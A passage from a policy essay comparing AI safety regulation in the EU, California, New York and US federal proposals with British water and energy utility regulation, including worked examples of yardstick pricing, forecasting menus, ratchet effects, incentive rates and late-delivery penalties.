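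So far this resembles California's law, with a shorter notice period. But the act itself imposes the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a company cannot amend the act. If a developer loosened its framework because a safeguard had proved infeasible, the Commission could decide that the new version no longer met the legal duty, even if the developer followed that version exactly.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Commission's powers as a sequence that begins with requests for documents and information. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request. It can also obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order the company to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's sale or use. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual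 turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million.

The act has no waiver for a provider that finds its duties infeasible, but it allows negotiation. Before the Commission orders a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This is much like an undertaking in utility regulation, and it is the clearest route in current law for a developer that cannot do what it first promised. The company can also challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

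Nobody yet knows how firmly the Commission will use these powers. It does not appear to have fined any model provider in its first four months with them.

### The White House accord and deception law

The US federal government has so far relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

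- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies and the administration agreed on some on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. But as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, no date has been set for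 the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it had reached a conclusion about its models, and the accord sets no legal penalty for missing the deadlines.

A public promise can still have legal consequences if it misleads people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, which covers claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A developer that advertised a safeguard it did not have could violate this ban, even if no statute specifically covered AI.

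The FTC can rarely fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It usually obtains an order, often for twenty years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each breach. Such an order could turn a voluntary safety promise into a binding commitment, but only for a company the FTC has already acted against. Deception law does little about a promise that a company withdraws openly. If a developer announces that it can no longer provide a safeguard and stops claiming to provide it, its later statements are true. The FTC would have to show that the original promise was misleading when the company made it, or while the company kept repeating it.

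Some senators want to give the FTC the more specific job of enforcing disclosure requirements on certain AI companies. Gold (2026) reported their proposal in September in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.

### Three federal bills and a leaked draft

Three proposals in Congress would give the government more direct control. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

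Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organizations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer would therefore have no federal standard to call infeasible. The government would have to decide that a model was dangerous enough to block.

Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, which would shift the burden of proof to the developer. If it could not build a required safeguard, or could not show that the safeguard worked, it could not release the model until the regulator was satisfied.

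The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before the companies used them internally or released them. The regulator could also require a developer to state limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, and to keep to them. According to a statement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would also create civil penalties, and emergency powers for models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

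Those emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. Anthropic withdrew its promises about the higher levels only nine months after switching on its ASL-3 protections, so the rules could be out of date before they applied. Hashim and colleagues describe no waiver procedure in any of the three bills. If Congress passes a bill without one, developers will still claim that they cannot meet some requirements, and officials will have to handle those claims through informal delays or lenient readings of the law that outsiders cannot easily check.

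The three proposals are far from certain to pass. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, which Politico obtained and published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of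 completing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. The draft would also override some state laws.

The figures of $1 billion and 50 people come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a framework has to address. Anthropic's draft would instead use them to limit when the government may act. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic told Politico that the draft set out sensible policies, which the company had been urging on federal and state lawmakers since June.

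The word "imminent" is the hardest part of Anthropic's draft to defend. Anthropic has had trouble telling whether its own models had crossed a threshold, even with full access to them. The draft would require the government to show considerably more than a crossed threshold before it could block a model, and any doubt would favor release.

The table shows where each regime stood in early December 2026 and what it would mean for a developer that could not keep a commitment.

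| Regime | Status | Who sets the standard | If the developer cannot comply | Enforcer and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force; no reported penalty | The developer | It can amend its framework, then publish the change and its reasons within 30 days | State Attorney General; $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | The developer, subject to state rules | Probably much as in California | State Attorney General and Department of Financial Services; $1 million, then $3 million |
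| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2, 2026; no apparent fine | The act sets the duty; the developer proposes how to meet it | It can offer binding commitments; the Commission can restrict the model | European Commission; €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Deception law | In force | The developer's own public claims | It must stop making the claim | FTC; usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
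| White House accord | Voluntary | Mostly the developer | No legal consequence | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | No binding federal safety standards | The government could block a dangerous model | Commerce Department regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | The licensing regime | No approval, so no release | Commerce Department regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The government | The Commerce Secretary could block release | Commerce Department; civil penalties |

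## Setting a target when the firm knows more than the regulator

Most current law lets AI developers decide how demanding their safety commitments are. A regulator that wanted to decide this itself, as New York's new office or the European Commission might, would have to choose what to require and how much. Most of its evidence would come from the companies it planned to regulate. Utility regulators have tried several ways of getting honest information from firms, with mixed success.

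### Outcomes, outputs and processes

A regulator that wants to stop sewage from flooding homes can set a target for the outcome, the number of homes flooded. It can instead require an output, such as 50 miles of new sewer, or a process, such as drawing up a drainage plan for approval.

Ofwat relied mainly on outputs until its 2014 price review, when it shifted towards outcomes. It did so mainly because outcomes leave companies freer to innovate, according to *PR24 redeterminations*, its defence of its latest targets against companies that disputed them. A company that has to lay 50 miles of sewer has no reason to ask whether clearing blockages would protect more homes for less money.

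But outcome targets lead to arguments about blame. Heavy rain can flood homes even where the sewers are in good order, and Northumbrian Water has asked for several targets to be adjusted to allow for events outside its control. Ofwat generally prefers to leave the targets alone and limit how much a company can lose by missing them.

Outputs are easier to check, and in 2024 Ofwat brought some of them back for investment projects, so that customers get their money back if a company doesn't deliver. But an output target can outlast the reason for it. Britain's gas networks were replacing old iron mains when the safety authorities gave them more discretion over the work. The energy regulator, Ofgem, still based the networks' allowances on the older, more expensive approach and had given itself no way to revisit them, according to *Review of the RIIO framework and RIIO-1 performance* (2018), a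 report for Ofgem by the consultancy CEPA.

| Type of target | Utility example | AI equivalent | What the firm and regulator can still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Fewer flooded homes | No serious misuse of a model | Whether the firm, an outsider or luck caused the result |
| Output | Miles of sewer replaced | A filter against weapons advice, or specified controls on model weights | Whether it works, and whether a better method now exists |
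| Process | An approved drainage plan | A published safety framework or an outside review | Whether the work was any good, and whether anyone acted on it |

Counting outcomes works for floods because they are common. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% with the safeguard and 82% without it, so a clean record would be almost no evidence that the safeguard worked. An AI regulator has to measure something it can observe before a catastrophe, such as the hours skilled testers need to get past a filter. This still leaves the developer free to choose how to build the filter.

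The California and New York laws mostly set process targets, such as requiring developers to publish a framework. A developer can hardly claim that publishing one is infeasible, but process targets guarantee less about safety than other kinds of target.

### Comparing one firm with another

Once it has a measure, the regulator needs a level. One source is yardstick comparison, which sets a firm's target from what similar firms achieve. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed that the price a regulated monopoly receives should depend on the costs of identical firms. In the simplest version, the regulator averages every firm's unit cost except the firm's own:

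price for firm i = (sum of the other firms' unit costs) ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of firms. Suppose three water companies, A, B and C, serve similar towns at yearly costs per household of £90, £100 and £110. Company C then finds a way to cut its cost to £100.

| Company | Cost before | Price before | Profit before | Cost after | Price after | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £90 | £105 | £15 | £90 | £100 | £10 |
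| B | £100 | £100 | £0 | £100 | £95 | −£5 |
| C | £110 | £95 | −£15 | £100 | £95 | −£5 |

Company C's price stays at £95 because its own cost does not enter the formula, so it keeps the whole £10 saving. The other two now receive £5 less, which gives them a new reason to cut costs. A company gains nothing by exaggerating its costs alone, since a false report from C would raise only the other two companies' prices. But if all three exaggerate by £10, all three prices rise by £10, and this is easier to arrange when there are fewer firms.

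The firms also have to be comparable. Shleifer extended the scheme to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. He pointed out that Medicare, the US health program for older people, already paid hospitals in a very similar way, at rates that depended on the diagnosis.

British regulators use a rougher version. Ofwat starts from the historical upper quartile for running costs, roughly the level the most efficient quarter of companies have achieved. It expects every company to reach the sector's median on several measures of service.

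Ofwat's target for supply interruptions is an average of five minutes per customer per year, counting only interruptions of more than three hours. Eight companies had reached that level between 2020 and 2024, and fourteen expected to reach it by 2029–30. Three companies that asked for an easier target (Anglian, Southern and South East) ranked 9th, 16th and 17th out of 17. Ofwat replied that giving poor performers an easier target would reward them for performing poorly.

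Companies complain that this traps the weakest of them. In the Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025), some describe a "doom loop" in which a struggling company receives too little money to catch up, misses its targets and then loses more money in penalties. The Commission agreed that differences between companies limit how far a regulator can rely on benchmarks. The economist Dieter Helm is less sympathetic. In *Water after the Cunliffe Commission*, he asks what else Ofwat was supposed to do and notes that a company can appeal if it thinks the comparison is unfair.

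Ofwat's handling of regional differences is a useful precedent. Its cost models already allow for urban rainfall and population density, and it gave one small company, Hafren Dyfrdwy, extra money to deal with a problem water main. A company that says its region is harder to serve therefore has to name a difference the models leave out and show how much it costs. An AI developer that says its model is harder to protect than a competitor's could face the same requirement.

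### Paying for an honest forecast

Even with yardsticks, a firm has a reason to overstate its difficulties if its own forecasts influence what it receives. If a network company privately expects to spend £100 million and persuades the regulator that it needs £120 million, it can keep some of the difference. Anglian, Southern and South East all asked for easier targets on interruptions, but Ofwat points out that no disputing company asked for a harder target where it expected to do well. Southern and South East, for example, forecast that they would beat their leakage targets. Ofwat was arguing its own case, but one would expect this pattern from firms that disclose only the information that helps them.

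The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole developed the theory of one solution, in which the regulator lets the firm choose from a menu of contracts. One contract sets a tight budget and lets the firm keep most of what it saves, while another sets a looser budget but lets it keep less of the savings. With the right terms, an efficient firm does best under the tight contract and an inefficient firm does best under the loose one. The regulator can then tell from the firm's choice how efficient it is, but has to leave an efficient firm some extra profit in return.

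Ofgem used a menu of this sort, the information quality incentive, for the companies that run local electricity networks. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to rule on an appeal about it, and the CMA's *British Gas Trading Limited* sets out how it worked. Ofgem made its own estimate of a company's efficient costs and compared it with the company's forecast. The comparison determined the company's allowance, the share of any underspend or overspend that fell to the company, and an upfront reward or penalty:

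allowance = 75% of Ofgem's estimate + 25% of the company's forecast

payoff = upfront payment + company's share × (allowance − actual spending)

Suppose Ofgem estimates costs of £100 million, and the company privately expects to spend the same. If the company forecasts £120 million, its allowance is £105 million and its share of any underspend is 50%. It underspends by £5 million and keeps £2.5 million, but pays an upfront penalty of £1.8 million, leaving £0.7 million. If it forecasts £100 million, it has no underspend to share but receives an upfront reward of £1.7 million. The company therefore earns £1 million more by forecasting honestly. Without the upfront penalty and reward, it would have earned more by inflating its forecast.

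The table gives the payoffs in millions of pounds for a wider range of cases, with Ofgem's estimate at £100 million throughout.

| Actual spending | Forecast of 90 | Forecast of 100 | Forecast of 110 | Forecast of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −4.3 |
| 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | −9.3 |

In every row, the company earns the most when its forecast equals what it later spends. Whatever it forecasts, it also earns more by spending less, so the menu rewards efficiency as well as honesty.

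The incentive to forecast honestly was weak, though. A company that expected to spend £100 million but forecast £110 million lost only £0.2 million. The table's figures also hold only if the company cannot influence Ofgem's estimate, but Ofgem derived that estimate partly by comparing the companies' own submissions. If the inflated forecast raised the estimate by 1%, to £101 million, the company would earn about £2.1 million, and an honest forecast would no longer be more profitable.

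Ofgem also changed the terms after the companies had submitted their plans. It cut its estimates of efficient costs so far that no company still in the scheme would have earned an upfront reward. It then moved the break-even point from 100% to 102.9% of its estimate to restore some of the rewards, at a cost to customers of about £290 million. British Gas, which pays to use the networks, appealed, arguing that the change came too late to improve the plans. Ofgem replied that companies would take less care next time if good forecasts went unrewarded. The CMA partly sided with British Gas, and its ruling cut the networks' revenue by around £105 million, according to *Electricity distribution*, a summary of the case by the consultancy Oxera.

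By 2018, Ofgem had doubts about the whole scheme. Its workshop presentation *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) reported that companies had systematically forecast more than they now expected to spend, in some groups by more than 20%. Ofgem acknowledged that some of the gap could have been real efficiency, but it had no sure way of telling how much.

One alternative in the presentation was to set stronger incentives for costs that Ofgem could better estimate itself. If Ofgem could independently estimate £600 million of a £1 billion plan, the company might keep 50% of savings on that part and nothing on the rest, an average of 30%. Oxera's *RIIO-ED2 framework decision* reports that Ofgem later proposed incentive rates that depend on its confidence in the costs, with a separate reward for good business plans.

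That approach suits AI better than the original menu does. A regulator can estimate fairly well what it costs to store model weights securely, because other industries protect valuable data too, but it has almost no independent basis for estimating how long it would take to build a reliable filter for a new kind of danger. Large rewards and penalties therefore make sense for secure storage, but for the filter they would depend mostly on luck.

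### The ratchet effect

A firm that does well this year shows the regulator what it can do, and may get a harder target as a result. This ratchet effect gives the firm a reason to hold back.

Suppose a water company can invest a one-off £12 million to earn £5 million a year in extra payments until the regulator tightens the target. If the regulator resets the target every year, the company earns only £5 million and loses money. If the target stays fixed for five years, investing at the start earns £25 million and is worthwhile. By the fourth year, only two years of payments remain, worth £10 million, so the company waits until after the next review. Fixed periods weaken the ratchet, but they also encourage firms to delay improvements when a review is near.

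The company must also believe that the regulator will leave the target alone. Helm recalls that the architects of privatisation intended five-year price caps to keep regulators from intervening (for water, the plan was originally ten years). Stephen Littlechild, who had devised the system, in effect had to redo the 1994 cap for electricity distribution. A windfall tax followed in 1997, and Helm thinks these promises never regained their credibility.

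Yardstick comparison also weakens the ratchet, because a firm's target then depends mostly on what other firms do. But firms that know one another well may all see that rapid improvement by one will lead to tougher targets for the rest.

Five years is too long for an AI safety target, since a state-of-the-art model can become obsolete in much less time. But a shorter fixed period makes the ratchet worse. Suppose a rule requires a filter to withstand 40 hours of expert attack, and a developer's filter withstands 100. If the developer expects the requirement to rise to 100 next year, it has a reason not to publish the result. A regulator could promise to tighten the rule during a stated period only in response to a new danger or other developers' results. Anthropic has voluntarily accepted something similar by committing to try to match a rival's markedly better safeguard when the cost is comparable.

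The regulator can also specify in advance which events will reopen a target. Ofgem's presentation lists several such devices for energy networks, including allowances that follow an index when prices are uncertain, and reopeners for uncertain requirements or timing. An AI regulator could reopen a target when a model passes a particular test or when outsiders publish a new way around a common safeguard. The developer would then know in advance what could change.

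### When a regulator grades the plans

Ofwat has also tried to get better information by grading the business plans that companies submit before a price control. Its *PR24 signposting document for quality and ambition assessment* (2023) says the aim is to encourage "high quality and stretching proposals". Oxera's *Initial analysis of Ofwat's DDs PR24* (2024) lists the draft results, published in July 2024. Ofwat rated Severn Trent and South West Water outstanding, and each would receive an extra 0.3 percentage points of return on its shareholders' investment if it met certain commitments. Ofwat rated ten companies standard and gave eight of them a small reward. South East Water lost 0.15 points for a lack of ambition. Ofwat judged the plans from Thames, Southern and Wessex inadequate and gave those companies the maximum penalty.

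Thames Water's penalty was £141 million. Its plan had asked for more money to maintain its pipes and treatment works, which were in the worst condition in the industry by Ofwat's own measures. Ofwat objected that Thames had not provided enough evidence for the request. The company can earn the money back at the 2029 review if it improves enough.

The Independent Water Commission concluded that grading had created an "invisible gap" between what companies asked for and what they needed to spend. A company that thought its pipes needed far more work than Ofwat expected could lose money just for making the case. Ofwat has said that it rejected no schemes on grounds of affordability in its 2019 review. Companies answer that its incentives deterred them from proposing the schemes, in which case the lack of rejections proves little.

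Much of the evidence for the gap came from companies that would like larger allowances, and requests that companies never made are hard to measure. Thames may also have deserved its penalty for a badly argued plan. But the complaint fits the design of the incentive. Under Ofgem's menu, a company that expected high costs still did best by admitting it, because the payoff depended partly on what it later spent. Ofwat's grades, by contrast, rewarded a company for agreeing with Ofwat from the start. Some companies told the CMA that the grading had encouraged low-cost plans that nobody could deliver.

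The Independent Water Commission recommended abolishing the grades. It also recommended giving each company a team of supervisors with engineering and financial expertise, whose judgment would balance the statistical models. Helm thinks supervisors would be expensive, would come mostly from the water companies, and would interfere more and more for fear of being blamed if something went wrong. The proposal in Congress to place government evaluators inside AI companies carries the same risks, and few qualified people work outside the leading developers.

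AI developers already face an informal version of Ofwat's grades. Ambitious frameworks win them praise from governments, the press and potential recruits, while openly admitting difficulty draws criticism, as it did for Anthropic in February 2026. A regulator that formally rewarded ambition would probably receive more ambitious promises and, when they fell due, more claims that they could not be met. It would do better to reward developers whose forecasts about their safeguards prove accurate.

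### A yardstick for a handful of developers

Only a few companies build the most capable models. Suppose outside testers attack the filters of three developers and need 20, 40 and 120 hours to get past them. Shleifer's formula, with hours in place of costs, would set each developer's target at the average of the other two, which gives 80, 70 and 30 hours. The weakest developer would have to make its filters hold out four times as long, while the strongest could cut its time by three quarters and still comply.

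This problem doesn't arise in the original scheme, because a water company that beats the yardstick keeps the extra profit. A minimum standard alone offers no such incentive, so an AI regulator would have to reward performance above the yardstick, perhaps with faster approvals, or forbid developers from falling below their own past performance. The second option is simpler but brings back the ratchet effect.

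The comparison would also require the same testers, the same methods and similar products. Developers now run different tests and describe the results in different words, so a regulator could not compare them fairly from their published reports and would have to commission the tests itself. But Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that if one of them has a safeguard working in March, the others should be able to match it by the end of the year.

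Even a fair comparison between developers measures only what they have achieved. Half of all water companies can reach the median for supply interruptions, and customers are tolerably safe whether or not their company does. But if every AI developer's filter fails within a day, so does the median filter. Comparison can show that a demand is achievable, but the regulator has to assess the danger itself to work out how much protection is enough.

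### Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold

Under if-then commitments, the firm usually decides whether its obligation has begun, a problem that water regulators seldom have. As Karnofsky noted, staff had a reason to conclude that a model was below the threshold. Suppose the required safeguards would cost a developer $300 million in delays and lost sales. If it wrongly says that its model is below the threshold, it has a 10% chance of being found out and losing $1 billion. The wrong answer has an expected cost of $100 million, so it saves the developer $200 million on average. This incentive can matter even if nobody lies, because people can sincerely settle on the convenient reading of ambiguous tests.

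Raising the penalty to more than $3 billion would correct the developer's incentives in this example, but no current AI law provides for a fixed fine of that size. It would be easier for the regulator to change the default and presume that every new model above a certain size has crossed the threshold until outside evaluators find otherwise. The developer would then have a strong reason to pay for good tests and give the evaluators proper access, because the safeguards would stay in place while doubt remained.

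Training computation is a convenient trigger for the presumption. The EU and California already use it to decide which models their rules cover, and it leaves little room for dispute, though it is a crude guide to danger. The approach will produce false alarms, so it is better suited to requiring filters than long pauses.

A menu could help with deadlines. Suppose a regulator doesn't know whether a developer needs six months or twelve to build a safeguard. It offers two contracts:

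| Contract | Deadline | Payment for signing | Charge for each month late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6 months | $10 million | $5 million |
| Slow | 12 months | None | $5 million |

A developer that needs six months gains $10 million under the fast contract and nothing under the slow one. A developer that needs twelve months would lose $20 million under the fast contract, because six months of charges exceed the payment, so it chooses the slow one. The regulator can therefore tell how long each developer needs from the contract it chooses.

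The sums have to be large enough to matter to a company with billions in revenue, and someone other than the developer has to decide when the safeguard is finished. The menu also works only if the developer knows roughly how long the job will take. For safeguards nobody has built before, the developer may be guessing almost as much as the regulator.

### Writing the measure before the deadline

Anthropic promised its sixfold safety margin before it had a way of measuring it.

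Water regulators usually work in the opposite order. Ofwat, the companies and consumer groups began discussing common measures for the 2025–30 price control in December 2020, and their working group met more than twenty times between 2021 and 2023. Ofwat published definitions in December 2022 and final versions two years later, just before the targets began. The group used the time partly to replace measures that companies had devised themselves. Ofwat cut company-specific targets from over 400 to seven, which made the companies much easier to compare.

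Four years of meetings would be absurd for AI, but the sequence can be compressed. A commitment about a filter might read roughly like this:

- By March 1, an outside body publishes a test and the rules for scoring it.
- By June 1, it runs the test on models already in use and publishes the results.
- By July 1, the regulator sets the required score, using those results and its own assessment of the danger.
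- From October 1, no new model above a stated size may go on sale without reaching that score.
- If the test is not ready by June 1, every new model above that size must have a specified set of existing safeguards until it is.

The last line matters most because, without it, a developer gains whenever the measurement runs late and has little reason to help the testers finish. The fallback is an output target, which may be clumsy, but the developer can see in advance that it can meet it. The spring trial run would also reveal an unreachable score before it became binding, while it was still easy to change.

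The commitment should also cover changes to the measure. The Environment Agency was expected to change how water companies report pollution incidents from 2026, which could make a company's record look better or worse even if its actual pollution stayed the same. Ofwat planned to consult on whether to reset the target. AI tests will change more often, because attackers learn and models come to recognize old questions. When testers adopt a new test, they can run it alongside the old one on the same models for a while and convert the required score to the new scale, so that neither side gains from the switch.

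### Models of strict and weak standards

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes how AI companies would respond to a minimum safety standard. It describes a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer first chooses how much to invest in performance and safety. The specialist then adds to both, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

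In the model, a weak standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no standard at all. Suppose that without regulation the developer takes safety to 6 on some scale and the specialist raises it to 10. If the regulator requires the specialist to reach 8, the developer can stop at 3 because it knows the specialist has to make up the difference, and the product goes on sale at 8. This happens only when the required level is no higher than the companies would have reached anyway, and it never happens when the rule applies to the developer alone.

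Holding both companies to a well-chosen standard can leave both better off. Each would gain if both invested more in safety, but without a rule each is tempted to leave the expense to the other. But if the standard is too strict, one company gives up and there is no product.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different conclusion about weak standards. This model has one developer and several competing businesses that use its AI. The businesses bargain with the developer over fees and bear the cost of accidents, which falls as either side invests in more safety training data:

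accident cost per unit sold = b ÷ n^β

Here n is the effective amount of safety data, b is how costly accidents are, and β is how quickly training reduces that cost. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost. The developer may invest too little because its fees do not capture the full benefit to its customers. Competition generally pushes the businesses to invest more than would maximize the industry's profit. Minimum standards raise safety whether they apply to the developer or to its customers, and the backfiring effect does not appear. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler cost assumptions and its lack of competition and bargaining.

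The backfiring result therefore depends on assumptions that nobody has tested against real companies. A standard that applies to the developer itself raises safety in both models, which gives some support to the EU's approach in its rules for general-purpose AI models. Neither model is very informative about catastrophes, because Tsoy explicitly excludes them, and Laufer and colleagues reduce safety to a single number that affects revenue.

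Both models also assume that the regulator can observe how safe a product is and enforce the minimum. They leave out the problem Ofgem's menu was meant to solve, which is that the firm knows what it can achieve and the regulator does not. In both models, a very strict standard can drive companies out of the market, but only if complying would make their business unprofitable. A real developer can threaten to leave even if it could comply and stay profitable.

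## Penalties and deadlines

A firm may miss even a well-designed target if missing it pays. Suppose a safeguard would cost an AI developer $50 million, and a regulator would notice its absence one time in four. The developer would save money by leaving it out unless the fine exceeded $200 million. In general, a penalty deters a firm that cares only about money if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

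Better detection can therefore take the place of bigger fines. If inspectors caught every breach, any fine above $50 million would be enough.

Penalties deter a firm less when it cannot pay them in full. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $200 million. A $400 million safeguard that removed the risk would prevent far more expected harm than it cost, but the company would be paying twice its own expected loss. A larger penalty would not change this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this problem, known as judgment-proofness, among several that weaken a firm's reasons to take care. Another is the hope of a government bailout, which also limits what the firm can lose.

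Regulators therefore need smaller penalties that apply before any disaster, when a firm misses a target or a deadline. British water regulation has a detailed set of these.

### Pricing a missed target

An outcome delivery incentive is a payment or penalty for each unit by which a water company beats or misses a performance target. If the target is 20 pollution incidents and the rate is £500,000 per incident, a company with 24 incidents loses £2 million and a company with 17 earns £1.5 million.

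Ideally the rate would equal what an avoided incident is worth to customers. A company would then prevent every incident that costs less than that to prevent, and leave the rest. In *PR24* (2023), Ofwat describes how it tried to find these values by surveying households. The survey asked which of two failures would affect them more, such as six hours without water or serious pollution in a river within five miles, and whether they would accept a failure in return for a stated sum.

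The answers were hard to use because customers can say how much they would dislike a hosepipe ban, but the target is for leakage. Ofwat needed to know how much a change in leakage alters the chance of a ban, and it could not establish this kind of link for half the measures. Most of the rates it did calculate fell outside the range it expected, and some were implausibly high or low.

Ofwat instead started from what investors could afford to lose:

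incentive rate = equity at risk ÷ likely range of performance

Ofwat put 0.5% of a company's equity at risk for a typical target, 0.4% for less important ones and 0.6% for priorities, using the survey to help rank them. Equity here means the part of the company's regulated value that Ofwat assumes shareholders have financed. To get a rate per incident, Ofwat divided the amount at risk by how far results might plausibly differ from the target, which it estimated from companies' past results, leaving out extreme ones. For a typical target, a company with £1 billion of equity would have £5 million at risk, and if its results might plausibly differ from the target by ten incidents, the rate would be £500,000 per incident. Ofwat then adjusted the rates to make them more consistent between companies.

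A rate calculated in this way reflects how much investors can afford to lose more than how much damage a failure does. An AI regulator would probably also have to start from what investors can afford, since few people could put a monetary value on a filter that resists attack for 40 hours instead of 20. Firms would then have a reason to argue for a wider range. Southern Water asked for a calculation that would have lowered its rate by widening the range for storm overflows from 40% to 85%.

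The CMA considered that request in *Water PR24 References* (2026), its decisions on the five companies that rejected their price controls. It refused to change the method but added a year of newer data.

Ofwat also limits how much a company can gain or lose on most targets. A cap limits the reward and a collar limits the penalty, in most cases to 0.5% of regulated equity. A deadband is a margin near the target within which the company pays nothing. The deadband for serious pollution, for example, allows each company one incident a year.

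These limits complicate the choice of rate. If a collar caps the penalty at £5 million, a company charged £500,000 per incident reaches the cap at ten incidents over the target, and one charged £1 million reaches it at five. A company that expects to finish eight over the target could save £1 million at the lower rate by preventing two incidents, but would save nothing at the higher rate. The CMA therefore thought that lower rates could sometimes give companies a stronger incentive, and it reduced the rates in three of the four areas it assessed on the basis of its newer data.

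Southern also wanted a collar on penalties for serious pollution incidents, arguing that hot weather made them more common. Ofwat answered that good maintenance could deal with the effects of weather. The CMA refused the collar because the industry's record was poor and the harm was significant. An AI regulator should be at least as reluctant to limit penalties for the most dangerous failures, because a developer that has reached the limit faces no further penalty if it fails again.

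Companies are also protected against large total penalties. Each year, a company pays penalties for missed targets in full up to 3% of its regulated equity, half of any amount between 3% and 5%, and a tenth of any amount above 5%. A company with £1 billion of equity and £70 million of penalties would pay the first £30 million in full, £10 million of the next £20 million and £2 million of the last £20 million, for a total of £42 million. Rewards are reduced in the same way. A separate mechanism halves the effect of unexpectedly high or low costs once they move shareholders' returns by more than 2% over the five years.

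South East Water and Southern complained that these protections begin too late. Southern calculated that it could lose about £182 million a year on targets and costs combined before the protections applied. The CMA nevertheless judged the balance of risks broadly fair. Water customers can benefit from forgiving part of a penalty, because they depend on the company and will eventually pay more if investors leave. The public would benefit much less from forgiving an AI developer whose unsafe model had already harmed people.

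### The charge for being late

Ofwat allowed the water companies £104 billion for 2025 to 2030, compared with £62 billion for the previous five years, according to the CMA. Spending on improvement projects roughly quadrupled. Companies had tended to leave such work until the end of each period, so Ofwat introduced yearly delivery targets for about £22 billion of the spending, with this formula:

yearly penalty per late unit = the unit's funding × the cost of capital

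reward per punctual unit = one third of that penalty

The cost of capital is the yearly return a company must pay its lenders and shareholders. Ofwat set it at 3.97%, and the CMA raised it to 4.20% for the five companies that appealed, according to Oxera's *CMA PR24 water redeterminations* (2026).

Suppose a company receives £1 million to build each of 100 identical storm tanks, all due in the same year. At 4.20%, the company pays £42,000 for each tank that is a year late and earns £14,000 for each one on time.

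| Tanks on time | Tanks one year late | Rewards | Penalties | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | £1.40m | £0 | +£1.40m |
| 90 | 10 | £1.26m | £0.42m | +£0.84m |
| 75 | 25 | £1.05m | £1.05m | £0 |
| 50 | 50 | £0.70m | £2.10m | −£1.40m |
| 0 | 100 | £0 | £4.20m | −£4.20m |

The company breaks even with 75 tanks on time, whatever the cost of capital, because three tanks on time always offset the penalty for one that is a year late. If the late tanks were two years late, their penalties would double, and the company would need about 86 on time to break even.

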